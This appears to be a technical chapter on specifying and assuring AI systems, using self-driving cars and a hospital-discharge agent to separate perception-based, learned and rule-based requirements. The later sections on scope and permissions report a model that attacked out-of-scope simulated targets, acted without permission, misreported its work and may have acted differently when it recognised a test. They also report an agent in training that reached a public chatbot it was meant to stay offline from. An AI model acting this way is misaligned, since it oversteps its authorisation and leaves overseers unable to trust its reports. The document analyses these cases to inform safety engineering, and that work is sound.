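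The arithmetic does not determine the split of 6, 3 and 1. Recognition gets the largest share because it is probably the hardest part to improve, and the rule layer and brakes get the smallest because engineers have better ways to make them reliable.

Road testing alone is a poor way to support the last share. At 20 occupied crossings an hour, 300,000 encounters take 15,000 hours. If one encounter in 1,000 needs full braking, that driving includes only about 300 emergency stops. A proof can cover the controller's logic, as described earlier, and engineers can assess the brakes using bench tests, failure records for each component and measured stopping distances. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, almost all of the 1 in 100,000 share is available for hardware faults.

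### How a rule inherits errors from its inputs

A system can still apply a proven rule to a wrong input. McDermid and colleagues give the example of altitude, which a system can derive from air pressure if it also corrects for temperature and weather. If the correction is wrong, a drone can obey a minimum-altitude rule according to its readings and still fly too low.

At the crossing, the braking rule inherits every missed pedestrian. Suppose the camera model misses someone in 6 of every 10,000 encounters, which is ten times the recognition share. The team adds a radar that misses one person in ten, and the car brakes if either sensor reports somebody. The car then overlooks a person only when both sensors do:

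P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera misses)

In 100,000 encounters, the camera model misses 60 people. If the radar's errors are independent of the camera's, the radar misses 6 of those 60, which is exactly as many as recognition's share allows.

Suppose that light fog, which the operational design domain allows, makes the radar miss half of the people the camera misses. Both sensors then miss the same 30 people in 100,000 encounters, which is five times recognition's share of the budget and three times the budget for the whole car.

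Testing the radar separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the 24 additional misses in 100,000 encounters raise its miss rate only from 10 to 10.02 percent. The team has to check how the radar performs in the encounters where the camera failed. If the team cannot improve the radar in those cases, the camera model must miss no more than 12 people in 100,000 encounters, one fifth as many as before.

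Radar usually copes with fog better than cameras do, so this example is deliberately pessimistic. But a parked van can hide a child from both sensors, and one mounting error or power fault can affect both. McDermid and colleagues note that developers of autonomous systems still have to search for single points of failure, as safety engineers have always done. A condition that defeats both sensors is a single point of failure, even though the sensors are separate devices.

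### What each interface must specify

An interface is the point where one component passes information to another. Each one needs a stated uncertainty, a maximum delay and a defined response when the information does not arrive. For the example car, the main entries might be:

| Interface | Uncertainty | Delay | If the input is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model to predictor | Positions within 0.5 metres, and how often they are worse | Every position carries the time of its image | Assume that a person who disappears from view is still there for 3 seconds |
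| Predictor to controller | A calibrated probability for each person | A new estimate every 0.1 seconds | Treat everyone near the crossing as about to step out |
| Camera model to controller | The rates of missed and false reports | A report reaches the controller within 0.1 seconds | Start braking after 0.2 seconds without an image |
| Speed sensor to controller | Within 1 km/h | At most 0.02 seconds old | Assume 50 km/h |

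The stated uncertainty has to describe the input that the next component will receive in use. Engineers may train and test a predictor on positions that people marked by hand. In the car, the positions come from the camera model and jump slightly from frame to frame, and a small jump can look like a person starting to walk. Engineers then need to test the predictor against its share of 3 in 100,000 twice, once with correct positions to measure its own errors and once with the camera model's output.

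A measurement that was correct when taken can be wrong by the time the controller uses it. At 50 km/h, a distance to a stationary object ahead measured 0.2 seconds ago is 2.8 metres too long, unless the controller knows when the image was taken and corrects for the delay. A delay limit can also determine where a model has to run. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that detects electric arcs in a switchboard, where decisions typically have to be made within a few milliseconds. Sending the data to a separate unit and then on to the circuit breaker could take too long, so the model would run at the sensor.

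The system must distinguish missing information from an empty road, so the camera model needs at least three output values: "person present", "no person present" and "unknown". With only the first two, the model could output "no person present" when mud covers the lens, and the braking rule would not stop the car.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its driverless vehicles over a related problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of them because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that happened after a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Neither report explains how the software responded while the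 officer was hidden. A suitable interface requirement would keep an order to stop in force until the car sees an order to go or has evidence that the officer has left.

Interfaces also change after a car is sold. Heyn and colleagues expect manufacturers to add functions by remote download, so a sensor may later supply data to functions that did not exist when engineers wrote its requirements. A parking function might work safely with a delay that would be fatal at 50 km/h. The interface document should therefore give the measured uncertainty and delay, not just state that the data are good enough for braking.

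### When preventing one crash causes another

The fallback responses in the table and the second sensor all make the car more cautious. But if an enforcement layer brakes hard for a false detection, the driver behind may run into the car. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) reviews an early study that found automated vehicles more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than in conventional mode.

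Heyn and colleagues quote a typical safety requirement for automatic emergency braking: "Unwanted emergency braking shall not occur." The car cannot measure whether braking is unwanted, even though the requirement looks rule-based. Only a car that never brakes by itself is certain to meet it. Engineers can replace the requirement with a limit on the rate of unwanted braking, then check how that rate changes with the rate at which the system fails to detect people.

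The two rates need a common unit. Suppose the example car meets one occupied crossing every 10 kilometres, so that 100,000 encounters correspond to a million kilometres. Suppose also that one needless full stop in 100 causes a rear-end collision. The team can set the confidence score at which the car brakes:

| Score needed to brake | People missed per million km | Needless full stops | Rear-end collisions |
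|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Medium | 6 | 1,000 | 10 |
| High | 20 | 200 | 2 |

The high setting exceeds the recognition share of 6, so the team can rule it out. Moving from medium to low prevents 3 misses and causes 20 more rear-end collisions. This trade is worthwhile if one missed person is at least 6.7 times as bad as one rear-end collision. To judge that, people need to know how often a missed person is hit, at what speed, and how badly rear-end collisions injure the people in both cars. The final choice is still a value judgement, and the team should record who made it.

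A rulebook can rank hitting a pedestrian as worse than being hit from behind, but this ranking does not settle the conflict, because the detection may be false. A car that followed the ranking without considering probabilities would brake fully even when a pedestrian was very unlikely to be there.

Requiring both sensors to detect a person before the car brakes would remove most false detections, but the car would miss anyone that either sensor missed, about one person in ten. A gradual response is a better way to reduce the conflict. If an uncertain report arrives 32 metres before the crossing, the example car can slow at 3 m/s² and be doing 40 km/h when it is 13.5 metres away. It can still stop from there if the sensors confirm the report, and if they don't, the driver behind has only had to brake gently. Gradual braking works only when the first report comes early, which gives the team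 a reason to require recognition at more than 19 metres.

### Training perception against the rules

An ordinary detector learns to match labels, and a label for a parked car on the other side of the road counts as much as one for a person directly ahead. Fan and colleagues instead trained a detector using the rule violations its errors caused a simulated car to commit. They trained three versions in clear weather and compared them on a map not used in training. Lower violation scores are better.

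| Training signal | Violations, clear weather | Violations, fog | Accuracy on objects ahead in the lane, clear weather | Accuracy on other objects, clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 105.6 | 479.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Rules | 76.5 | 129.4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The rules helped most in fog. The detector trained only on rules caused no unnecessary braking in either weather condition, so it did not become safer just by stopping more often. Its collision score was still above zero, so training on a rule did not guarantee that the car would satisfy it.

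For a pedestrian crossing, the last column is the most worrying. The rules considered only objects in the car's own lane, which excludes a person at the kerb, and the rule-trained detector became less accurate on objects outside it in clear weather. To use this method at a crossing, engineers would have to write rules that also penalise missing people who are about to enter the lane. Training on both labels and rules avoided the loss of accuracy, but in clear weather the collision score was slightly worse than with labels alone.

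Fan and colleagues also give conditions under which their controller breaks no rules if perception is correct. One condition is that the set of objects ahead stays the same from one time step to the next. The guarantee therefore does not cover the most dangerous moment at the crossing, when somebody steps out from behind a van.

The experiment was small. The rule-based training used 100 simulated drives of 10 seconds each, about 17 minutes in total, and the results have no margins of error. In later work described above, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) and Sheng and colleagues (2026) also train on scores for whole drives, but they train the model that drives the car, not a separate detector. Their results therefore do not show whether Fan's result holds for other detectors or on real roads.

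### What tests of the complete system add

Testing the whole car against its limit of 10 dangerous failures in 100,000 encounters takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters, fewer than testing any of the three parts against its own share of that limit. But if the team tested only the whole car, a pass would not show that the rule layer meets its limit of 1 in 100,000, and the team would have to repeat the whole test after retraining any model.

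The complete test checks the assumptions behind the budget. If every part has passed its own test and the car still has 9 dangerous failures in 30,000 encounters, three times the permitted rate, the problem is probably in how the parts behave together. Perhaps the sensors fail at the same time, or two individually tolerable errors add up. A shared computer might also delay the braking command whenever the street is crowded, which testing one component at a time would not reveal.

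Testers can provoke such problems on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. They can cover the camera, delay a message by 0.2 seconds, or add half a metre to a distance reading, then check whether the car responds as the interface table requires. They should also test what happens when fog thickens on the way to the crossing. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system always stays within its intended domain, and their process includes safe behaviour outside it.

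### What crash rates say about each category

The largest tests of complete systems are the services already on the road. Waymo publishes the latest comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in five US metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. By type of crash, the numbers with an injury were:

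| Crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96 percent |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 percent |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86 percent |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48 percent |

Waymo produced these results itself, although it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and the crash reports are public. The figures for human drivers come from police records, so Waymo raises their injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day.

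The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers'. The judgements are subjective, but the difference is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain. The injury results need more care because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had no occupants who could be injured.

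Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which one benchmark was newer cars with modern driver aids. Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims. This answers the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment safe.

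The results apply only to Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate comparable rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, but it cannot show how often any company's vehicles crash. Raw counts are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November, but this may mostly reflect how much more Waymo drives.

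For perception-based requirements, the most relevant figure is the 7 crashes that injured pedestrians. Allowing for chance, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14, which is still far below 93. Such a low rate would be very unlikely if the cars often overlooked people in their path. But it does not give a miss rate per encounter, because Waymo reports miles rather than encounters, and a pedestrian the car overlooks may jump back unhurt. The IIHS study had only one crash with a pedestrian, which is too few for any conclusion.

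Rear-end crashes provide some evidence about learned behaviour and false braking. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often, and that difference could be due to chance. Needless braking would produce this pattern, but so would perfect braking, since a car has little control over the driver behind it. However, the totals give no sign that Waymo avoids other crashes by causing more rear-end ones.

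Crash rates are least useful for checking rule-based requirements, because a car can break a rule many times without hitting anyone. The Straits Times reports that US regulators are investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and that most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed a fix. California has also banned the cars from freeways because they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its cars entering closed freeway lanes, and its crash comparison covers only surface streets, so the freeway violations would not have changed its results. Regulators found the violations by looking at individual incidents, which is also the only way to learn whether a car failed to recognise a school bus's flashing lights or recognised them and drove on.

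## Applying the categories when one model does everything

In an end-to-end driving system, one neural network turns sensor data into the car's path for the next few seconds, or even into steering and braking commands. Engineers train the network as a whole. If the example car worked this way, it would have no separate camera model, predictor or braking controller. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) notes that engineers lose the interfaces that used to let them test each module. Language-model agents raise the same problem outside driving, because one model may read a document, interpret it and act on it.

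The three categories classify requirements rather than components, so they should still apply when one model replaces the separate components. But the example car's requirements refer to reports and signals that a single network doesn't produce, so engineers have to rewrite those requirements.

| Category | Car with three components | Car with one network |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Report anyone on the crossing by 19 metres, within a stated miss rate | The planned path responds to anyone on the crossing by 19 metres, within a stated miss rate |
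| Learned | Estimate the probability that a person will step out | Slow down within the accepted range for people at the kerb |
| Rule-based | Brake fully within 0.1 seconds of the occupied-crossing signal | Never follow a path onto the crossing while a separate detector reports someone on it |

Testers can check the new perception-based requirement by running each simulated encounter twice, with and without the pedestrian. Suppose the car fails to stop for the pedestrian in 60 of 1,000 pairs. In 45 of the 60, the car follows the same path in both runs, so the network did not respond to the pedestrian. In the other 15, the car slows down too late, so the network responded but planned badly. The test can't show whether the network failed to detect the 45 pedestrians or detected them and drove on. With separate components, testers could find out from the camera model's log.

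The rule-based requirement is harder to apply because a rule needs a machine-readable condition, and here engineers have to add a separate detector to supply it. The requirements can therefore stay separate in a system built around a single model, but only if engineers restore at least one separate component.

### Whether intermediate outputs show what drives the car

Some end-to-end systems also output a description of the scene, such as an overhead map of occupied space or a forecast of how other road users will move. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), these outputs give clues to how a model interprets a scene but little insight into how the network works internally.

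Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. The parts of the system pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people cannot read directly, and Waymo can train the whole system end to end. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form, which Waymo uses to check safety while the car drives. A tester could measure the miss rate from the list of objects. But the car's path might depend on something in the embeddings that the list leaves out, so it would also help to know how often a listed pedestrian has no effect on the path, which Waymo's post doesn't report.

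Vision-language-action models seem to offer more to inspect, because they write out their reasoning before they output a path. NVIDIA promotes its Alpamayo models as making driving decisions "inspectable and auditable" by giving a readable explanation for each manoeuvre. A sentence such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing, so I will stop" would show both what the model recognised and what it decided, but only if the sentence affects the driving.

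Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models, two of them from the Alpamayo family. They took the reasoning a model had written and changed its meaning, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the way is clear. They then had the model produce a path from the altered text and the original images. Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

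effect of meaning = change in path after altering the meaning − change in path after paraphrasing

Suppose the altered text moves the end of the path by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3. The change in meaning then accounts for the difference of 0.2 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the end of the path by 4 metres, the change in meaning has 5 percent as much effect. These figures are illustrative, but Manalu and colleagues found that changes in meaning had small effects compared with blanking the cameras, across models and benchmarks.

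Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, so even a small share of its effect could matter in some scenes. A car that still stops for a pedestrian after someone falsifies its reasoning text is also safer than one that follows the false text. The result is a problem only for people who want to use the text as evidence, because if reversing the stated reason hardly changes the path, a correct stated reason is weak evidence that the car will stop.

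Manalu and colleagues also took the object named in the models' reasoning, erased it from the camera images along with its shadows and reflections, and reran the models. Overall, they conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. Testers could erase objects in the same way to run the paired test above on real recordings instead of simulated ones.

One possible explanation, from the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), is that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without using the text to produce the path.

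*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on a related question. In one scene, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked vehicle. The light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. The best model correctly answered 70.6 percent of questions about such differences. Guessing would score about 46 percent, and four models scored lower.

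Models that answered questions better did not predict better paths when the scene changed. With at most 13 models, only a fairly strong correlation (above about 0.55) would have been statistically significant, so a weaker one may exist. Still, a model's good answers about pedestrians can't replace testing how it drives near them.

Motzkus and Bernhard instead trained a small second network to express the driving model's internal numbers as combinations of a few "concepts" from a large dictionary. They interpreted each concept partly by looking at the scenes that activated it most. When they suppressed concepts linked to errors, the driving model scored better on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. These concepts therefore affect the driving, which the tests above could not show for written reasoning.

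At the crossing, engineers could look for a concept that activates when a pedestrian is ahead, measure how often it fails to activate, and suppress it to check whether braking depends on it. That would come close to a perception test inside the network. However, the network might represent some pedestrians through concepts that nobody has identified, and engineers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining.

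### Systems that keep a separate check

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end driving because people cannot easily understand how such a system decides. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo's cars therefore have an independent validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

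Waymo's validation layer is an enforcement layer, but it is itself based on AI, unlike the few lines of provable code described earlier. Outsiders also can't easily judge how independent it is of the main model. According to the 2025 post, the model that generates the car's paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals to locate people, a pedestrian missing from the main model's output could also be missing from the check.

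NVIDIA describes a different arrangement for its DRIVE AV software, in which a safety-certified "classical" system for perception and planning runs beside the end-to-end one. The company says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this architecture. A second system with its own perception could supply the separate detector that the rule in the table needs. However, NVIDIA's descriptions of its own product are not evidence of how reliably the classical system catches the end-to-end system's mistakes.

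### The case for a single network

Developers who prefer a single network argue that interfaces discard information. The example car's camera model gives the predictor only positions, so the predictor cannot take into account that the man at the kerb is looking at his phone. If the camera model reports only people with a confidence score above 0.5, the predictor receives nothing about a person with a score of 0.4, whereas a single network could slow the car slightly. Engineers can add gaze and confidence to the interface, but only if they think to do so.

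Errors can also grow as they pass from one module to the next. *VLAD* (2025) lists reducing such errors as a main advantage of end-to-end driving. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Tesla's earlier modular approach was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult", as Understanding AI reports in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He has also called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined", according to the blog post *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*.

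These objections are strongest for learned requirements, where nobody can list in advance everything that matters. Waymo partly agrees, because it found that a system of many specialised modules became unmaintainable as it grew, and it now prefers fewer, larger models. This is perhaps the most persuasive support for the argument, since Waymo also insists on a separate check.

The evidence that a pure end-to-end car would injure fewer people is weaker. Motzkus and Bernhard note that unified models achieve the best results on open-loop benchmarks, where other traffic does not react to the car, so a mistake has no consequences. Waymo uses both large learned models and a separate check, so its low crash rates do not show which design is better. A fair comparison would give both designs the same sensors and training data and measure dangerous failures of the whole car.

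If a car driven by a single network proved safer in that comparison, it would be hard to justify choosing the more dangerous car just because engineers could explain it better. But the manufacturer would depend almost entirely on tests of the whole car, which it would have to repeat after every retraining.

### What a hospital-discharge agent has to get right

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a search of patient records or a booking form. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) works through a hypothetical agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. Within it, a coordinating agent divides the work among three others. One compares the patient's medicines in the hospital and pharmacy records, another deals with insurers and appointments, and the third drafts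 instructions for the patient. The same language model could run all four, so this division does not by itself separate reading from judging.

Arora and colleagues do not use the three categories, but most of what they specify fits them.

| Requirement on the agent | What settles whether it was met | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Read the medicines, doses and insurer's decision correctly | The records and letters themselves | Perception-based |
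| Judge which differences between medication lists matter, and what the patient needs to be told | Clinicians' verdicts | Learned |
| Draft discharge instructions, but leave approval to a clinician | The log of actions and approvals | Rule-based |
| Never sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders | The log of actions | Rule-based |

The last two rows differ in what approval allows. Arora and colleagues give the agent three levels of authority: actions it may take alone (such as reading the chart), actions it may only propose, and actions it may never take, even with approval. Sending the instructions is at the third level, so a person has to send them after a clinician has approved them.

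The agent can meet its reading requirement and still draft dangerous instructions if the record is wrong. For example, a patient may have stopped taking a tablet without telling anyone. "The records show what the patient takes" is therefore a domain assumption that somebody has to check with the patient.

The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per medicine or per discharge. Suppose the agent misreads 1 in 1,000 medicines and each patient takes ten. If the errors are independent, about 1 discharge in 100 contains a misread medicine. A test report that gives only the per-medicine rate would make the risk to a patient look about ten times lower than it is.

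Several of the agent's rules also depend on it reading correctly. One requires it to pass any conflict between medication lists to a clinician if the conflict is still unresolved after a set number of attempts. Like the braking rule, this rule does nothing when the model misses the conflict that should trigger it, even though the rule looks exact. Another rule requires the agent to stop when chart data have been missing for two hours, and it has the same weakness if the model itself judges whether anything is missing.

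Before building an agent, a team has to justify it against six criteria, including whether the steps are too unpredictable for a fixed program and whether people can limit the harm. The discharge agent passes. A second example, an agent that reviews software changes, fails four of the six, and Arora and colleagues recommend a simpler model that only answers prompts. Teams can therefore often choose whether to have one model do everything.

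One criterion is a measurable advantage, which for the discharge agent means that delays and medication errors must fall by at least 20 percent over 90 patients. Setting the threshold in advance is sensible, but 90 patients are too few to measure the change in errors reliably. If 30 percent of discharges had an error before (again an illustrative figure), the expected count would be 27 out of 90 and the target about 22. Chance alone often changes such a count by four or five. Even 90 discharges without any error would support only the claim that fewer than 3.3 percent have one. Arora and colleagues developed their framework with advice from two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it on real agents.

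### Agentic Problem Frames

*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) starts from the same relation as Zave and Jackson, with K instead of D for domain knowledge. Park argues that nobody can fully specify an agent at design time, because requests such as "prepare for my business trip to Busan next week" are too vague. The agent has to turn each request into a specification when the request arrives, using company rules, past trips and the available tools.

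The engineers write a job description that sets the agent's goal, surroundings, authority, information and method of evaluation. Evaluation has two parts. A "callback" checks a fact, such as whether the e-ticket has arrived by email. A "confirm" step checks whether the result is what the user wanted, and whoever carried out the task is not allowed to give this approval.

These parts correspond fairly closely to the three categories. Callbacks check facts, as tests of recognition do; confirmation relies on judgement; and the limits on authority are rules. For the discharge agent, a callback would check the clinic's calendar to verify that the appointment was booked, and a clinician would confirm that it suits the patient.

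Arora and colleagues criticise Park's framework for leaving out levels of authority and rules about memory. The criticism about memory seems right, since Park treats stored experience mainly as an asset and sets no time for deleting it. The criticism about authority is overstated, because Park's other example, an agent that supervises industrial equipment, may stop a machine on its own authority but needs a manager's approval to restart it or pay for parts. This example also shows that the right limits depend on which action is safer, such as stopping the machine or, for the discharge agent, usually leaving the decision to a clinician.

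Park also presents a formula in which repeated action and checking bring the system closer and closer to meeting its requirement. The formula is better understood as an assumption than as the proof Park calls it. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose and approves it, the system stores the mistake as confirmed knowledge and may repeat it. Later improvement also doesn't help the first patient who receives the wrong dose. The two case studies are conceptual, and Park is looking for partners to test the framework in practice.

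### Rules in prompts, in training and in permissions

The requirement "The agent shall never change a standing medication order" is rule-based however engineers implement it, but the implementation determines what evidence can show that the agent meets it. Engineers can write the rule into the prompt (the text the model receives with each task), train the model to refuse such changes, or give the agent an account without permission to change orders in the record system.

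A prompted rule depends on the model's learned tendency to follow instructions, and a trained rule depends on what the model learned from examples or rewards. The evidence for either is therefore a measurement of how often the model follows the rule, even though the rule allows no exceptions. For illustration, if the agent broke the rule in 1 of every 1,000 discharges and a group of hospitals handled 50,000 discharges a year, it would make 50 forbidden changes a year. With the restricted account, the agent should make no forbidden changes as long as the record system works, and engineers can examine that system by ordinary means.

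Published measurements are scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye reports in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* that the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated targets in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests.

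These rates describe how the models behaved without outside enforcement, but they aren't compliance rates for a prompted rule. In some tests, the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, and Astra sometimes attacked anyway. Eastern Eye gives no separate rate for those tests. The institute also found cases where the model reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it. The institute cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

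There appears to be no comparable rate for rules enforced through permissions. The nearest comparison is the ROAD-R experiment described earlier, where penalizing violations during training hardly reduced them, while correcting the output removed them all. The model in that experiment labeled videos of road scenes, so the result only suggests what would happen with an agent.

Permissions can also have gaps. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A hospital could not take back a wrong message to a patient in that time, so a monitor that only raises an alarm is not enough for such actions.

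Permissions also can't express every rule. The record system can block a changed order, but it can't detect whether drafted instructions are too confusing for a particular patient. Two permitted actions can also cause harm together, for example if the agent reads a full chart and then copies too much of it into an insurer's form. Arora and colleagues therefore want rules about combinations of tools, with checks by a person or ordinary code before anything changes. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists monitors that check the order of events. Such a monitor could enforce a rule that a clinician must approve the exact version of any instructions before anyone sends them to a patient.

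### Authorised scope and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, or misreported what it had done.

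The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it remains difficult to balance persistence against staying within the permitted scope, according to Digital Trends in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Persistence is a learned requirement because nobody can write an exact rule for how hard to try, while many limits on scope are rules. When OpenAI relies on training for both, rewarding one may weaken the other. If permissions enforced the limits, developers could train for persistence with less risk, although no list of permissions covers everything a user would consider out of scope.

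OpenAI has not published how often the model overstepped, and the public account comes mainly from an interview Jain gave to the Wall Street Journal. The case shows that OpenAI treated scope as a condition for release, but not how much outside enforcement would have helped.

The inaccurate reports matter most when an agent's work needs human approval. A clinician who reads "both medication lists checked, no conflicts" may sign without looking further. The record system should therefore log which lists the agent opened and show the clinician that log next to the draft.

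## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

The people who approve a car for the road need to see what supports each claim about its safety. A manufacturer can show them this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

Engineers often draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. The main claim is at the top. Below it, a "strategy" shows how the engineers divided the claim into smaller ones. They keep dividing until evidence, such as a test report, directly supports each of the smallest claims. Other boxes give the context and assumptions, so a reader can see when a claim stops applying.

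### A safety case for the example car

The main claim for the example car is that, within its operational design domain, it fails to brake in time in at most 10 of every 100,000 encounters with a person in its path. The strategy is to argue separately about each category and about their combination, using the limits from the error budget. All figures for the car are illustrative.

| Branch | Claim, per 100,000 encounters | Evidence | Likeliest gap |
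|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | The car misses somebody, or recognises them too late, in at most 6 | 50,000 encounters without a miss, with separate results for each group of people | Too few encounters with rare groups, such as children at night |
| Learned | Given correct positions, the predictor dangerously underestimates the risk in at most 3 | 100,000 encounters without such an error, and calibration near the braking threshold | The people in the recordings were reacting to a car that drove differently |
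| Rule-based | Given correct inputs, the car fails to brake as the rule requires in at most 1 | A proof for the controller, timing measurements, brake tests and failure records | A signal does not mean what the rule assumes |
| Combination | At most 10 encounters are dangerous, including those in which every part meets its own requirement | 30,000 encounters of the whole car without a dangerous failure, and track tests with blocked cameras and delayed messages | One cause, such as fog, affects several parts at once |

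Each branch divides further. The claim about recognition depends on five smaller claims:

- A limit of 6 in 100,000 is strict enough for the harm that a miss can cause.
- The test encounters resemble those in the operational design domain.
- The testers knew where every person really was.
- The model missed nobody in 50,000 encounters.
- Customers' cars run the same model as the test cars, on the same kind of computer.

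The test report supports only the claim that the model missed nobody during the test drives. If those drives avoided streets near schools, the report is still accurate, but this branch of the safety case fails.

Goal Structuring Notation has no column for likely gaps. Adding one seems worthwhile because a team making the safety case for its own product is more likely to look for supporting evidence than for mistakes.

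### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for assuring machine-learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using a stop-sign detector as an example. Each stage has a template for part of the safety case, which the team using AMLAS fills in with its own claims and evidence.

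1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, then give the component safety requirements that do not mention machine learning. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. It may report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of frames, and must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
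2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into measures for a model. Its mean average precision, a score that combines missed, false and badly placed detections, must be at least 0.90. It must stay there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, and hidden or damaged signs. Expert reviews or simulations check whether the translation still serves the original requirements.
3. **Data.** The team sets requirements for the data and collects three separate sets, one for development, one for internal tests and one for final verification. The example's images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't use. It also adds synthetic images because it has too few with heavy rain.
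4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models and log the reasons for their choices, such as starting from a network built for a self-driving truck. Among the candidates that pass the internal tests, they choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** Testers working independently of the developers use data that the developers have not seen. These data deliberately contain many hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. Formal verification can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't change the answer, but it does not yet work for many networks of industrial size.
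6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and check their assumptions about hardware, software and inputs. The car's computer needs a compressed version that stores numbers less precisely, so they run the verification tests again on that computer. Monitoring continues while the car is in use.

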